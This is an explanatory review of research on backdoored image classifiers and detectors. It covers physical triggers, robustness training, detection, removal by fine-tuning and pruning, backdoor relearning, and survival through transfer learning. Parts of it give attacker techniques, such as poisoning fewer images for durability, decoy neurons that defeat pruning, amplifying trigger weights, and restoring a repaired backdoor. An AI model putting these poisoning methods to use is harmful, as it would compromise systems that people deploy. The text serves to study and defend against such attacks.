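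The larger triggers, sunglasses and a bandana, still had high success rates when Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed or added noise to the test photographs, even where clean accuracy fell noticeably. In a small test on new videos filmed in a different setting, the bandana worked on 95% of the face images.

In an experiment closer to a sticker on a sign, the same researchers stuck a yellow smiling emoji on nine kinds of everyday objects, such as mugs, laptops and running shoes, and photographed 40 examples of each. The success rate and clean accuracy both reached about 90% once a tenth of the training pictures had the sticker. However, the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a public collection, while the stickered ones were taken in the researchers' own surroundings, so the network might have learned to recognise those surroundings as well as the sticker.

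In the main experiment, the attacker could poison photographs of all ten people. When Wenger and colleagues added 65 public figures and let the attacker poison only photographs of the original ten people, the sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time. The success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

An attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the trigger. Wenger and colleagues trained some models on faces with sunglasses or a bandana pasted on by computer, then tested them on people wearing the real thing. The real objects activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. This gives the Post-it result much better support, although it covers only two large objects in a fixed position relative to the face.

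### Training with varied placements

The usual way to make a backdoor more robust is to vary the trigger during training. Li, Zhai and colleagues did this by flipping, shrinking and shifting the stamped pictures at random. In the notation of the stamping formula, they replaced the attacker's second sum with

Σ L(f(T(A(x, m, Δ))), t) over the stamped pictures

where T is a random transformation, drawn again each time the network trains on a picture. The loss is now low only if the network gives the target label t across the whole range of transformations. With this change, the attack succeeded on 100% of pictures even after flipping or shrinking. The test used the same kinds of transformation as the training, though, so it doesn't show how the backdoor would respond to other changes.

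They also printed some of the stamped pictures and photographed the prints from near and far. The varied backdoor worked on every photograph they showed, while the fixed one failed on all of them. They showed only a few examples and reported no success rate. The test is also easier than putting a sticker on a curved surface, because the trigger and the object are printed on the same flat sheet.

Ordinary training can supply some of this variation without any effort by the attacker. Wenger and colleagues flipped their training photographs, including the poisoned ones, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width. They did this to get more out of a small dataset, as many honest trainers do. If a victim does the same to a dataset that contains stamped pictures, the trigger moves too, which probably makes the backdoor more robust.

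In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to object detection, where a model has to find and label every object in a scene. They first tested a fixed trigger at different sizes, training with a 50-pixel square in the top left corner of 640 × 640 pictures and resizing the square at test time. The success rate was 87% at the original size and about 70% at 100 pixels, but under 10% at 10 pixels. A sticker that is too far away is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for the attacker than one that is too close.

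Using two training positions instead of one raised the average success rate across the picture from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the positions. The attack still worked best near those positions.

Their full attack uses a mug as the trigger. They photographed it from several sides and randomly varied the view, size and position during training. Their mask, M₍p,s,v₎, has subscripts for position, scale and viewing angle. They define M as 1 inside a rectangle set by p and s, and 0 elsewhere. The viewing angle v therefore selects which photograph of the mug goes into the rectangle, so changing it affects the pattern more than the mask.

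To test the attack, they placed the trigger at points 50 pixels apart across each picture and averaged the success rates:

| Attack | Trigger in the top left corner | Average over all positions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed trigger, six goals | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| *DETOUR*, six goals | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| Fixed trigger, relabelling only | 85.2% | 4.5% |
| *DETOUR*, relabelling only | 84.7% | 82.6% |

The six goals include making the detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there. Relabelling every object as a person is the goal most similar to the attacks on image classifiers, and the fixed trigger did worst on it. The improvement required poisoning 30% of the training data for the relabelling attacks and 70% for those that hide objects. Liu, Qiao and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the whole training process.

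The mug is a real object, but the reported tests paste photographs of it into existing pictures. A pasted mug doesn't take on the light and shadows of the scene, and nothing stands in front of it. The results are good evidence that a backdoor can tolerate changes in position, size and viewing angle, but not that this one works when someone puts the mug in front of a camera.

With varied training, the stamping formula can still describe each picture using some mask and pattern, but the poisoned pictures no longer share a single pair (m, Δ). The network has to learn something closer to an ordinary object class, such as "mug", and connect that to the attacker's chosen output.

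*CIS-BA* (2025) replaces the patch with a spatial interaction between objects in the scene. In tests on real-world videos, the attack's success rate was near 100% against both target detectors on the four videos that covered a broad range of conditions. The rate fell by only about 5% on two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances. Six videos are a small sample, and results for arrangements of objects don't show how well a printed sticker would work. A 2025 review by Abbasi and colleagues still describes physical triggers as effective in many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

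### Detecting a physical trigger

Physical triggers can be harder to detect than a white square. Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small mask, on their face models. It flagged 60% of the models with a dot trigger, 30% with tape and 10% with sunglasses, but none with a tattoo or bandana. A large object such as a bandana may need a mask too large for Neural Cleanse to flag, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the tattoos were small.

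STRIP, a defence that lays other pictures over the input, caught between 11% and 41% of the photographs with a trigger. Real objects tend to fade when another picture is laid over them, whereas a bright digital square stays visible. Wenger and colleagues also found that photographs with and without a trigger activated many of the same neurons, which weakens defences that look for a separate group of backdoor neurons.

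However, objects that resemble a physical trigger can activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues tested the bandana models on 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves and headbands, and more than half activated the backdoor over 50% of the time. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated the sunglasses models. But three of the volunteers wore glasses in their clean photographs, which had taught the models that glasses alone don't mean the target label. When the researchers retrained the models without those three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Such accidents could alert a user to the backdoor long before an attack.

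*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for identifying which wearable item, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, activates a compromised model. The method put the right item among its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

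## Does more training on clean images erase the backdoor?

A user who suspects a downloaded classifier can fine-tune it on clean, correctly labelled pictures, keeping the same classes and classification layer. Ordinary fine-tuning can remove a patch backdoor if the attacker stamped about 10% of the training pictures and the user sets a high enough learning rate. It often fails if the attacker stamped 5% or fewer. Stronger methods can bring the attack success rate close to zero even then, but most of the repaired models quickly relearn the backdoor when trained on a few stamped pictures.

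### Two opposed expectations

Clean training may overwrite the backdoor. On a clean dataset, linking the trigger to the target label no longer lowers the loss, so training does nothing to preserve that link as the weights change to fit the clean images. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) summarises an earlier evaluation on flower photographs and CIFAR-10, in which a few epochs (passes through the data) on a small clean set made the backdoors ineffective without hurting the models' performance.

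The opposite expectation is that clean training can't reach the backdoor, because of how training calculates its corrections. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the non-linear function φ. It outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take one such unit, with inputs h from the layer before, incoming weights w and a constant b:

z = w·h + b

a = max(0, z)

The unit's output a goes to a unit in the next layer through an outgoing weight u. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the loss L responds to a small change in that weight. If s is the total input to the next unit, the chain rule gives

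∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · 1[z > 0] · h

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂a) · 1[z > 0]

∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂s) · a

where 1[z > 0] equals 1 if z is positive and 0 if not. When z is negative, a is zero and so are all three gradients. If z is negative on every clean picture, clean training leaves w, b and u exactly as they were, however long it lasts.

For example, a unit might detect the white 3 × 3 square by adding the nine pixel values and subtracting 8. On the square, z = 9 − 8 = 1, and the unit is active. On a clean corner with an average brightness of 0.5, z = 4.5 − 8 = −3.5, and the unit outputs zero. If no clean picture has a much brighter corner, clean training will leave the detector intact.

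Weight decay weakens this conclusion slightly. Many trainers use it to shrink every weight a little at each step, whatever its gradient. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, and a decay λ, a plain gradient step is

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

When the gradient is zero, each step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ), so (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of it remains after T steps. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.0005 and 10,000 steps, the weights keep about 95% of their size. With η = 0.1, they keep about 61%. If b and u decay too, the unit's effect on the next layer shrinks to the square of these fractions, about 90% and 37%. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes the decay about ten times as fast at its common setting of 0.9. In batches of 128, 10,000 steps take 26 epochs on 50,000 images but 1,250 epochs on 1,000, which is a lot of training for a user with little data.

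The gradient argument applies only to the silent unit's own weights, though. Training can still change the earlier layers, which produce h, until a stamped picture no longer makes z positive. It can also change the later layers so that other evidence outweighs the trigger.

The argument also holds only if the unit outputs zero on every clean picture. A clean corner with an average brightness of 0.95 gives z = 0.55, which is enough for a correction. The backdoor neurons that Wang, Yao and colleagues measured in *Neural Cleanse* were somewhat active without the trigger. Even then, the correction may be weak, because the gradient for each output score is the probability the network gives that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. If the network already gives the right label a probability of 0.98, each of these gradients is at most 0.02 in size.

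### Removing silent neurons first

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, put this to the test on three backdoored networks:

- The face network gave anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses the name of a chosen person. The researchers had added the sunglasses to the faces of 180 of the 1,283 people in the dataset.
- The speech network heard a spoken digit as the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise. The noise was in 300 of 3,300 training recordings.
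- The traffic-sign network misread signs with a Post-it note on them. The researchers had added a stamped copy of every training picture, with a random wrong label, so half of the training set was poisoned.

The traffic-sign attack was untargeted, so they measured its success as 1 − (accuracy on stamped signs ÷ accuracy on clean signs).

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
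|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 13% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs (untargeted) | 99.1% | 92.1% | 35% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning alone erased one backdoor, weakened another and hardly affected the third. Liu and colleagues argue that it fails when the backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, because fine-tuning then produces no gradient to change them. This is plausible for the traffic signs, where the fine-tuned network still classified only about 7% of stamped signs correctly.

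Liu and colleagues also looked inside the face network, where the backdoor neurons in the last convolutional layer were clearly active with the sunglasses and dormant without them. By their explanation, this backdoor should have survived fine-tuning, but fine-tuning removed it completely. Changes elsewhere in the network may have stopped the sunglasses from activating those neurons, or stopped the neurons from determining the network's output. So finding dormant neurons isn't enough to predict that a backdoor will survive.

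To prune the network, the user runs clean inputs through it, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor stamped inputs. The next deletions remove neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack starts to fail. Further deletions remove neurons that are needed to classify clean inputs, and accuracy drops. For the "Pruning" column, the researchers stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%.

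Pruning first helps because it deletes the neurons that fine-tuning can't correct. Fine-tuning then repairs the damage pruning does to clean accuracy. The combination never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the treated traffic-sign network correctly classified about 62% of signs stamped with the trigger.

An attacker who expects pruning can prepare for it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, pruned its dormant neurons, trained the backdoor into the remaining ones, and put the pruned neurons back as decoys. Clean and stamped inputs then activated the same neurons. In face recognition, pruning alone no longer worked, because removing the backdoor also reduced clean accuracy to below 23%.

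This attack is also a second test of the gradient argument, which implies that fine-tuning should work better when clean inputs activate the backdoor's neurons. Fine-tuning did work better on traffic signs, where it cut the success rate from 89.9% to 41.9%. It did not work better on speech, where the success rate after fine-tuning was 52.0%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary backdoor. The gradient argument describes a real obstacle to fine-tuning, but it is a poor predictor of the outcome.

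### Larger training steps

Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise would amount to training from scratch. A high learning rate can disturb the weights in a similar way. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that the learning rate determined whether a backdoor survived.

In one study, researchers poisoned 10% of the training pictures, using five attacks that included Gu and colleagues' patch and a blended trigger. They then trained every layer further. In the tests where the classes stayed the same, they used a clean version of the original training set for this. Ordinary fine-tuning at the original learning rate was poor at removing the backdoors, and the blended trigger still had a success rate of 97.8% on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs.

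Fine-tuning clearly worked better at higher learning rates. At 0.001 the trigger's effect faded gradually over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original rate was 0.001 or 0.0001, so the rate at which fine-tuning starts to work is uncertain.

The backdoor probably disappears so fast because the large steps change the rest of the network so much that the trigger no longer produces the activations the backdoor relied on. Weight decay is too slow to explain it. One epoch of 50,000 images in batches of 256 takes 196 steps, and with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a silent unit's weights would keep 99% of their size.

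Batch normalisation, a standard part of the network that Sha and colleagues used, may also help erase the backdoor. It rescales each channel's inputs according to the pictures in the current batch. A channel that was inactive on clean pictures can become active when every picture in the batch is clean, and training can then correct it.

A constant high learning rate also damages accuracy on clean images, so Sha and colleagues alternate high rates, which erase the backdoor, with low rates, which preserve that accuracy. They call this method super-fine-tuning. For about ten epochs, the rate repeatedly rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After that, it peaks at only 0.001.

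On CIFAR-10, this cut the blended trigger's success rate from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy at about 94%. The patch trigger's success rate started at 95.4%, and the paper reports its final value as 6.9%, 7.3% or 0.9% in different places. All of these final rates are below the 10% expected from a classifier that ignores the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer working, whichever figure is right.

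These results required a lot of clean data. With 20% of the clean training set, the blended trigger's success rate fell to 4.4%, but with 10% it stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak rate to 0.3 solved this in most cases but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%. A user who has the whole clean training set could also train a new model from scratch, so for that user the method, which took about five minutes on one GPU, mainly saves time.

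### Fewer stamped pictures

All of Sha and colleagues' attacks poisoned 10% of the data, which is a lot for an attacker who can only add pictures to a public dataset. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), Min, Qin and colleagues varied the rate from 20% down to 0.5%. They used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and tried learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03 for full fine-tuning.

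When the attacker had stamped at least 10% of the pictures, both full fine-tuning and training only the last layer worked against the patch. Training only the last layer did slightly better, leaving the patch with success rates below 5%. At poisoning rates of 5% or less, both methods failed. With 1% of the pictures stamped, the patch's success rate was 100% before full fine-tuning and 99.83% after it. The pattern was the same on two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on German road signs.

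An attacker can therefore make a backdoor more durable by poisoning fewer images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain the trigger, and it still works every time before fine-tuning.

Factors other than the poisoning rate also matter. The traffic-sign backdoor in *Fine-Pruning* survived fine-tuning even though half the training pictures were stamped. At a 10% poisoning rate, full fine-tuning removed the blended trigger in Min and colleagues' tests but not in Sha and colleagues'. Min and colleagues used learning rates at least ten times as high, which is probably the main reason for the difference.

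The newest measurements of plain fine-tuning against the patch come from Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*. They ran two set-ups on CIFAR-10 and counted the backdoor as cleared if its success rate was 5% or less:

| Set-up | Poisoning rate | Average success rate after fine-tuning | Runs cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BackdoorBench, a public benchmark | 10% | 1.5% | 11 of 11 |
| Their own | 5% | 37% | 1 of 8 |

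This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning stops working somewhere between 10% and 5%. But the set-ups differ in other ways, including the exact network, and Xu and colleagues don't compare their success rates directly. Their experiments cover only ResNet and VGG networks, two older families of convolutional network.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses the same two poisoning rates for its white 3 × 3 square trigger, also on ResNet and VGG networks. Min and colleagues' figures therefore still seem to be the most direct evidence for rates of 1% and below.

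Xu and colleagues mainly study how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. In the BackdoorBench set-up, fine-tuning lowered the backdoored models' clean accuracy by 2.10 percentage points. The same fine-tuning lowered it by only 0.13 points in matching models trained with at most ten stamped images, too few to create a backdoor.

They also found that BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate when it trains models with three of its 16 attacks, including the warping attack WaNet. These models start with unusually low accuracy, so fine-tuning seems to improve them. The patch attack doesn't have this problem, but a claim that fine-tuning removes backdoors without reducing accuracy may depend on results from those three attacks.

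### Moving the stamped pictures away from the target class

Min and colleagues explain the effect of the poisoning rate with two-dimensional maps of the representations just before the last layer, drawn for the blended attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the stamped pictures formed a group separate from the clean pictures of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed.

If a dog image stamped with the trigger has nearly the same representation as a clean aeroplane image, retraining the last layer can't separate them. The earlier layers have to change enough to represent them differently, and ordinary fine-tuning apparently doesn't change them that much.

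Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that clean training can correct a network only in regions of its representation that contain clean pictures, so a backdoor should last longer if its stamped pictures lie far from the clean ones. This extends the gradient argument from single neurons to whole regions.

Both mechanisms may operate. A stamped picture close to the target class is hard to relabel without also relabelling clean pictures, while a distant one is not corrected directly, so its label changes only if the weights that determine it drift. The second case would depend heavily on the learning rate, as Sha and colleagues observed. Min and colleagues' measurements at different poisoning rates are more reliable than their explanation of them, because two-dimensional maps can distort distances and they drew theirs for a blended trigger, not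 a patch.

They did test the explanation by forcing the representations to change. In one test, they replaced the last layer's weights with random ones and then trained the whole network on the same classes. In another, they froze the random last layer and trained only the earlier layers, which had to produce new representations to suit it. The results for the patch are as follows:

| Further training | Success rate, 1% poisoned | Success rate, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned |
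|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 94.5% |
| Last layer only | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Every layer | 99.8% | 99.1% | 92.1% |
| Every layer, after resetting the last | 16.7% | 79.3% | 93.4% |
| All but the last, which is reset and frozen | 3.2% | 7.4% | 91.6% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.01% | 0.02% | 92.8% |

Freezing a random last layer worked much better than just resetting it, which supports the idea that the earlier layers have to change. It also cost about three points of clean accuracy. Feature shift tuning, the method Min and colleagues recommend, aims to get the same change at a lower cost. It starts from a random last layer and trains the whole network to minimise

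L + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with the length of w fixed at the length of w₀

Here L is the usual loss on clean pictures, w is the last layer's current weights, and w₀ is its weights in the backdoored model. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when w and w₀ point in similar directions, so minimising it turns w away from w₀. The earlier layers then have to change their representations to keep clean pictures correctly classified. The length of w is fixed because training could otherwise lower the second term without limit by making w larger. The constant α, which was 0.2 for CIFAR-10, sets how much the second term counts relative to L.

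Ten epochs of further training on 1,000 clean images were enough to cut the average success rate across all the attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.52%. The average stayed below 2% in a test with only 50 clean images.

On VGG19, whose classifier has several layers, the method failed until Min and colleagues applied it to all of those layers. On Swin, a vision transformer trained on images of 200 kinds of object, it held the patch's success rate to 1.4% or less but lowered accuracy on clean images by five to six points. A rival form of fine-tuning, designed to find weights that still work well after small changes, left the patch with a success rate of 60% to 98% on the same transformer.

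Wang, Li and Wong report that improved fine-tuning methods of this kind often reduce the success rates of existing attacks to nearly zero. A user who knows about these methods can therefore defend against backdoors much better than one who simply continues training.

### Relearning the backdoor

A success rate near zero means the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain parts of the backdoor. One test is to train the repaired model on some stamped pictures again and see how quickly it relearns the backdoor.

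Sha and colleagues retrained a repaired CIFAR-10 model with the patch stamped on 10% of the pictures, and the attack's success rate reached 93.5% within two epochs. A clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. With 1% stamped, the clean model took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while models repaired by various methods passed that level in three to six.

The choice of repair method matters. With 0.1% of images stamped, a model repaired by super-fine-tuning had a success rate of 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for a model repaired by another method. The comparison with a clean model would be more convincing if the clean model had first gone through the same repair, because the repair itself might make a network learn new things faster.

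Min and some of the same colleagues ran a stricter test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They repaired backdoored models with five methods, including feature shift tuning, then trained each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 pictures. These included some stamped pictures, but less than 1% as many as the original attack used. If the attacker had stamped 2,500 pictures, the repaired model would see fewer than 25 stamped ones.

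Clean models didn't learn the backdoor from so few examples, but all the repaired models recovered it quickly. The backdoor's success rate rose by about 85 percentage points on average after feature shift tuning, and by about 82 after a pruning method. The five repair methods didn't include plain fine-tuning.

Models stayed clean in this test if the user had repaired them by stamping the real trigger on pictures and training the network to give the correct labels. For the patch at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack's success rate was 0.94% after this repair and 1.08% after the attempt to restore the backdoor. Most users don't know the trigger, though, and the repair Min and colleagues tried with a trigger recovered from the model held up less well.

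They then mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original. For most repair methods, the trigger's success rate rose above 20% once the original's weights made up more than half of the mixture. For repairs that used the real trigger, it stayed low until the original's share reached about 80%. Most repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, when the weights are still close to ones that would let it work.

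An attacker can exploit this by retraining only if they can influence the model's later training data. However, Min and colleagues found a way to restore the backdoor without changing the repaired model. They trained a second network to add a faint pattern, different for each picture, to stamped pictures, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 255. This raised the attack's success rate by 66 percentage points on average, with little effect on clean models or on pictures without the trigger. Training this network requires a repaired model, and patterns made for one repair method had an average success rate of 32% on models repaired by other methods.

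The proposed remedy, path-aware minimization, also starts from a recovered trigger. At each step, it moves the weights partway back towards the backdoored model, calculates the correction needed there, and applies it to the repaired model. This moves the repaired model further from the backdoored one. At a 5% poisoning rate, the patch's success rate on ResNet-18 was 1.1% after the repair and 3.9% after an attempt to restore the backdoor. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

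## What happens when the model is moved to new classes?

All the further training described so far kept the model's classes, so the attacker's target label was still one of the outputs. Adapting the model to new classes removes that label. A conventional backdoor then usually loses its target, and the attacker can no longer control the adapted model's output. However, if the user copies the early layers unchanged, the trigger can still cause the adapted model to make more mistakes. In the best-known test, on road signs, accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with the trigger than without it.

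### Why the target disappears

The classification layer computes a score for each class from the representation r just before it:

score = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + b

In the classification layer, each class has its own weights v and constant b. Poisoned training creates units in the teacher's earlier layers that respond to the trigger. It also gives those units large weights towards the target label, which push the teacher to predict that label when the units detect the trigger.

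Transfer learning separates the two:

1. The user copies the earlier layers, including the trigger units.
2. The user discards the classification layer, including the weights that connected those units to the target label.
3. The user adds a new classification layer, which starts with small random weights, and trains it on clean pictures of the new classes.

The third step could repair the connection only if at least one training picture contained the trigger. If a trigger unit outputs zero on every clean picture, clean training can't correct its weights in the new layer, so they stay at their random starting values (apart from any weight decay). This lack of updates can preserve a backdoor when the classes stay the same, but here it prevents the new layer from learning a response to the trigger.

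### A toy example

As an invented example, suppose one trigger unit outputs 0 on clean pictures and 8 on stamped ones. In the teacher, the unit's weight towards the target label is 1.5 higher than its weight towards the correct label. Adding the trigger therefore raises the target's score by 1.5 × 8 = 12 relative to the correct label's. If the correct label was ahead by 3, the target is now ahead by 9.

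In the student, two new classes, A and B, start with weights of 0.01 and 0.05 on this unit, and clean training doesn't change them. The trigger adds 0.08 to A's score and 0.40 to B's, so B gains 0.32 on A. If the student classified a picture of class A correctly by a margin of 3 without the trigger, it still classifies the picture as A with the trigger.

An attacker could multiply the unit's output by 20 before releasing the teacher. B then gains 0.04 × 160 = 6.4, and the student gives the wrong answer.

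| Model | Unit's output on a stamped picture | Difference in weights | Shift in scores | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Teacher | 8 | 1.5 | 12 | Target wins by 9 |
| Student | 8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | A wins by 2.68 |
| Student, unit multiplied by 20 | 160 | 0.04 | 6.4 | B wins by 3.4 |

Class B was the result of the random numbers in the new layer, not anyone's choice. Another user of the same teacher model would start with different numbers.

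A real network may have many trigger units. If 100 of them each shift the scores by about 0.32 in random directions, the shifts partly cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.32 = 3.2. That is just enough to overcome a margin of 3, so a student can misclassify stamped pictures even if the attacker hasn't amplified anything.

If the user retrained only the last layer, the trigger pushes the scores in the same direction for every picture, because the student's weights are fixed after training. A strong trigger may therefore send most stamped pictures to a single class. An attacker who can query the student could find out which class it is, but couldn't have chosen it in advance. If the user retrained several layers, the push first passes through non-linear functions, so its effect also depends on the picture and the errors may spread over several classes.

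### From US signs to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested this in 2017 with their road-sign detector. In their scenario, an attacker trains a backdoored network on three classes of US signs and publishes it. A user downloads it to recognise five classes of Swedish signs, keeps the convolutional layers, and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. For comparison, they did the same with a US network that had no backdoor.

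The attack counted as a success if the Swedish network was about as accurate as the backdoor-free one on clean signs but much less accurate on signs stamped with the trigger. This definition doesn't include a target class.

| Swedish class | Honest network, clean accuracy | Backdoored network, clean accuracy | Honest network, change with trigger (points) | Backdoored network, change with trigger (points) |
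|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Information | 69.5% | 74.0% | +2.4 | −11.6 |
| Mandatory | 55.3% | 69.0% | −4.8 | −22.3 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7% | 85.8% | −4.3 | −8.3 |
| Warning | 68.1% | 63.5% | −17.3 | −22.6 |
| Other | 59.3% | 61.4% | −2.4 | −17.2 |
| Average | 72.7% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −13.3 |

On average, the trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2% and the backdoored network's from 74.9% to 61.6%, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the loss. The averages in the last row aren't the simple means of the five classes, probably because some classes have more signs than others. The simple means give losses of 5.3 and 16.4 points, which also differ by about 11 points.

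The results for single classes are less clear. Warning signs had the largest drop in the backdoored network, 22.6 points, but the honest network also lost 17.3 points on them, so most of the drop probably comes from the trigger covering part of the sign. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network lost 22.3 points and the honest one only 4.8, but the two networks also differed by 13.7 points on mandatory signs without the trigger. Accuracy on a single class seems to vary a lot from one network to another, so the 11 points are a rough estimate.

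A user who tested only clean signs would have had no reason to suspect the backdoored network, since it was 2.2 points more accurate than the one without a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues also found that neurons in the last convolutional layer that had responded only to the trigger in the US network responded to it on Swedish signs too. This is expected, because the user hadn't changed any layers up to that point.

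The experiment can't show whether a backdoor's target class survives transfer. Gu and colleagues' activation maps for the US network come from their random-label attack, so the network they transferred probably had no single target class. They also report only how often the Swedish network was wrong, not which classes it predicted.

### Where the 25% figure comes from

Gu and colleagues write in the BadNets abstract that the backdoor can persist through retraining and lower accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger is present. That figure comes from a version of the backdoor that they deliberately strengthened. Without the strengthening, the backdoor lowered accuracy by only 13.3 points.

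To strengthen the backdoor, they multiplied the incoming weights of the three groups of trigger neurons in the US network by a factor k. They then built a new Swedish network from each strengthened version.

| k | Clean accuracy | Stamped accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
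| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

On stamped signs at k = 20, the strengthened network's accuracy was 45.1%, 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. The 25% therefore seems to come from comparing two networks. Within the strengthened network, the trigger lowered accuracy by 23.2 points, from 68.3% to 45.1%.

Gu and colleagues say this version lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but their table shows a larger drop. At k = 20, clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than the honest Swedish network's and 6.6 points lower than the unstrengthened backdoored network's.

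As in the toy example, a larger signal from the trigger neurons does more damage, but most of the benefit to the attacker comes from the first increases in k. Raising k from 1 to 10 widened the gap between clean and stamped accuracy by 8.3 points, while raising it from 50 to 100 added only half a point. Clean accuracy kept falling as k rose, perhaps because the trigger neurons also respond slightly to some clean signs and the larger weights amplify this.

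Users who trained only the strengthened network might not notice the loss of accuracy, because they would have no backdoor-free Swedish network to compare it with. They could also test the US network on US signs before adapting it. The strengthening changes the US network too, but the published results cover only the Swedish networks.

### Two meanings of survival

Two years later, Yao and colleagues wrote that transfer learning would "completely" disrupt any malicious rules in a teacher. In the slides for their conference talk, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, they describe such a backdoor as "wiped out". These claims appear to contradict the Swedish experiment, where the model still made extra errors on stamped signs.

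The two teams' attacks have different goals. Yao and colleagues want the student to classify stamped pictures as one particular class, such as a certain employee in a company's face recognition system. The teacher recognises celebrities, so the attacker can't use the employee's name as a false label. Any celebrity label used instead disappears with the old classification layer. Gu and colleagues want only to make the student commit many more errors on stamped pictures.

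A conventional backdoor is a rule such as "if there is a yellow square, answer speed limit". Discarding the classification layer removes the link between the square and that answer. If the convolutional layers are frozen, the student model can still detect the square, but its response depends on new weights that nobody trained for that trigger. The attacker therefore loses all control over the answer, although the trigger can still affect the student's behaviour.

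The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* says that a backdoored teacher makes the student less accurate on stamped pictures "to some extent". But *Deep Learning Backdoors*, another 2020 review, lists survival through transfer learning as an open problem, because fine-tuning a few layers can make a backdoor ineffective.

How much the difference matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to enter a building as a particular employee gains little from a face recognition system that makes more random mistakes, but an attacker who only wants a car to misread road signs might be satisfied with a 13-point drop in accuracy, and more so with a 25-point drop.

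An attacker who wants the student to have a conventional backdoor with a chosen target would have to poison the student itself. Yao and colleagues consider this difficult because the attacker would have only the short time between transfer learning and deployment to do so.

### Updating every layer

In the Swedish experiment, the frozen layers kept the trigger detector intact. To test transfer without frozen layers, Sha and colleagues planted backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures. They then replaced the classification layer and trained every layer on either CIFAR-10 or German road signs.

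The original target was no longer one of the classes, so they needed a new way to measure success. They counted how many stamped pictures the student put in one and the same class, which they describe as random. On CIFAR-10, the patch backdoor gave these results:

| Further training | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Starting value | 94.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 1 epoch | 37.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 20 epochs | About 20% |
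| Ordinary fine-tuning, 100 epochs | 22.1% |
| Super-fine-tuning, within 3 epochs | 9.6% |

It isn't clear which task the starting value was measured on. It may be the teacher's success rate on its original classes. It could also come from the student before any training, because even a random classification layer tends to give the same label to pictures with nearly identical representations.

The 22.1% rate that remains after ordinary fine-tuning is about twice the 10% expected from a student that ignores the trigger. If the count includes pictures that belong to the class, and the student still labels those correctly, about 13% of the other pictures were assigned to it because of the trigger or ordinary mistakes. This excess may come from what remains of the backdoor in units that clean training can't change, which would also explain why the rate stopped falling after 20 epochs.

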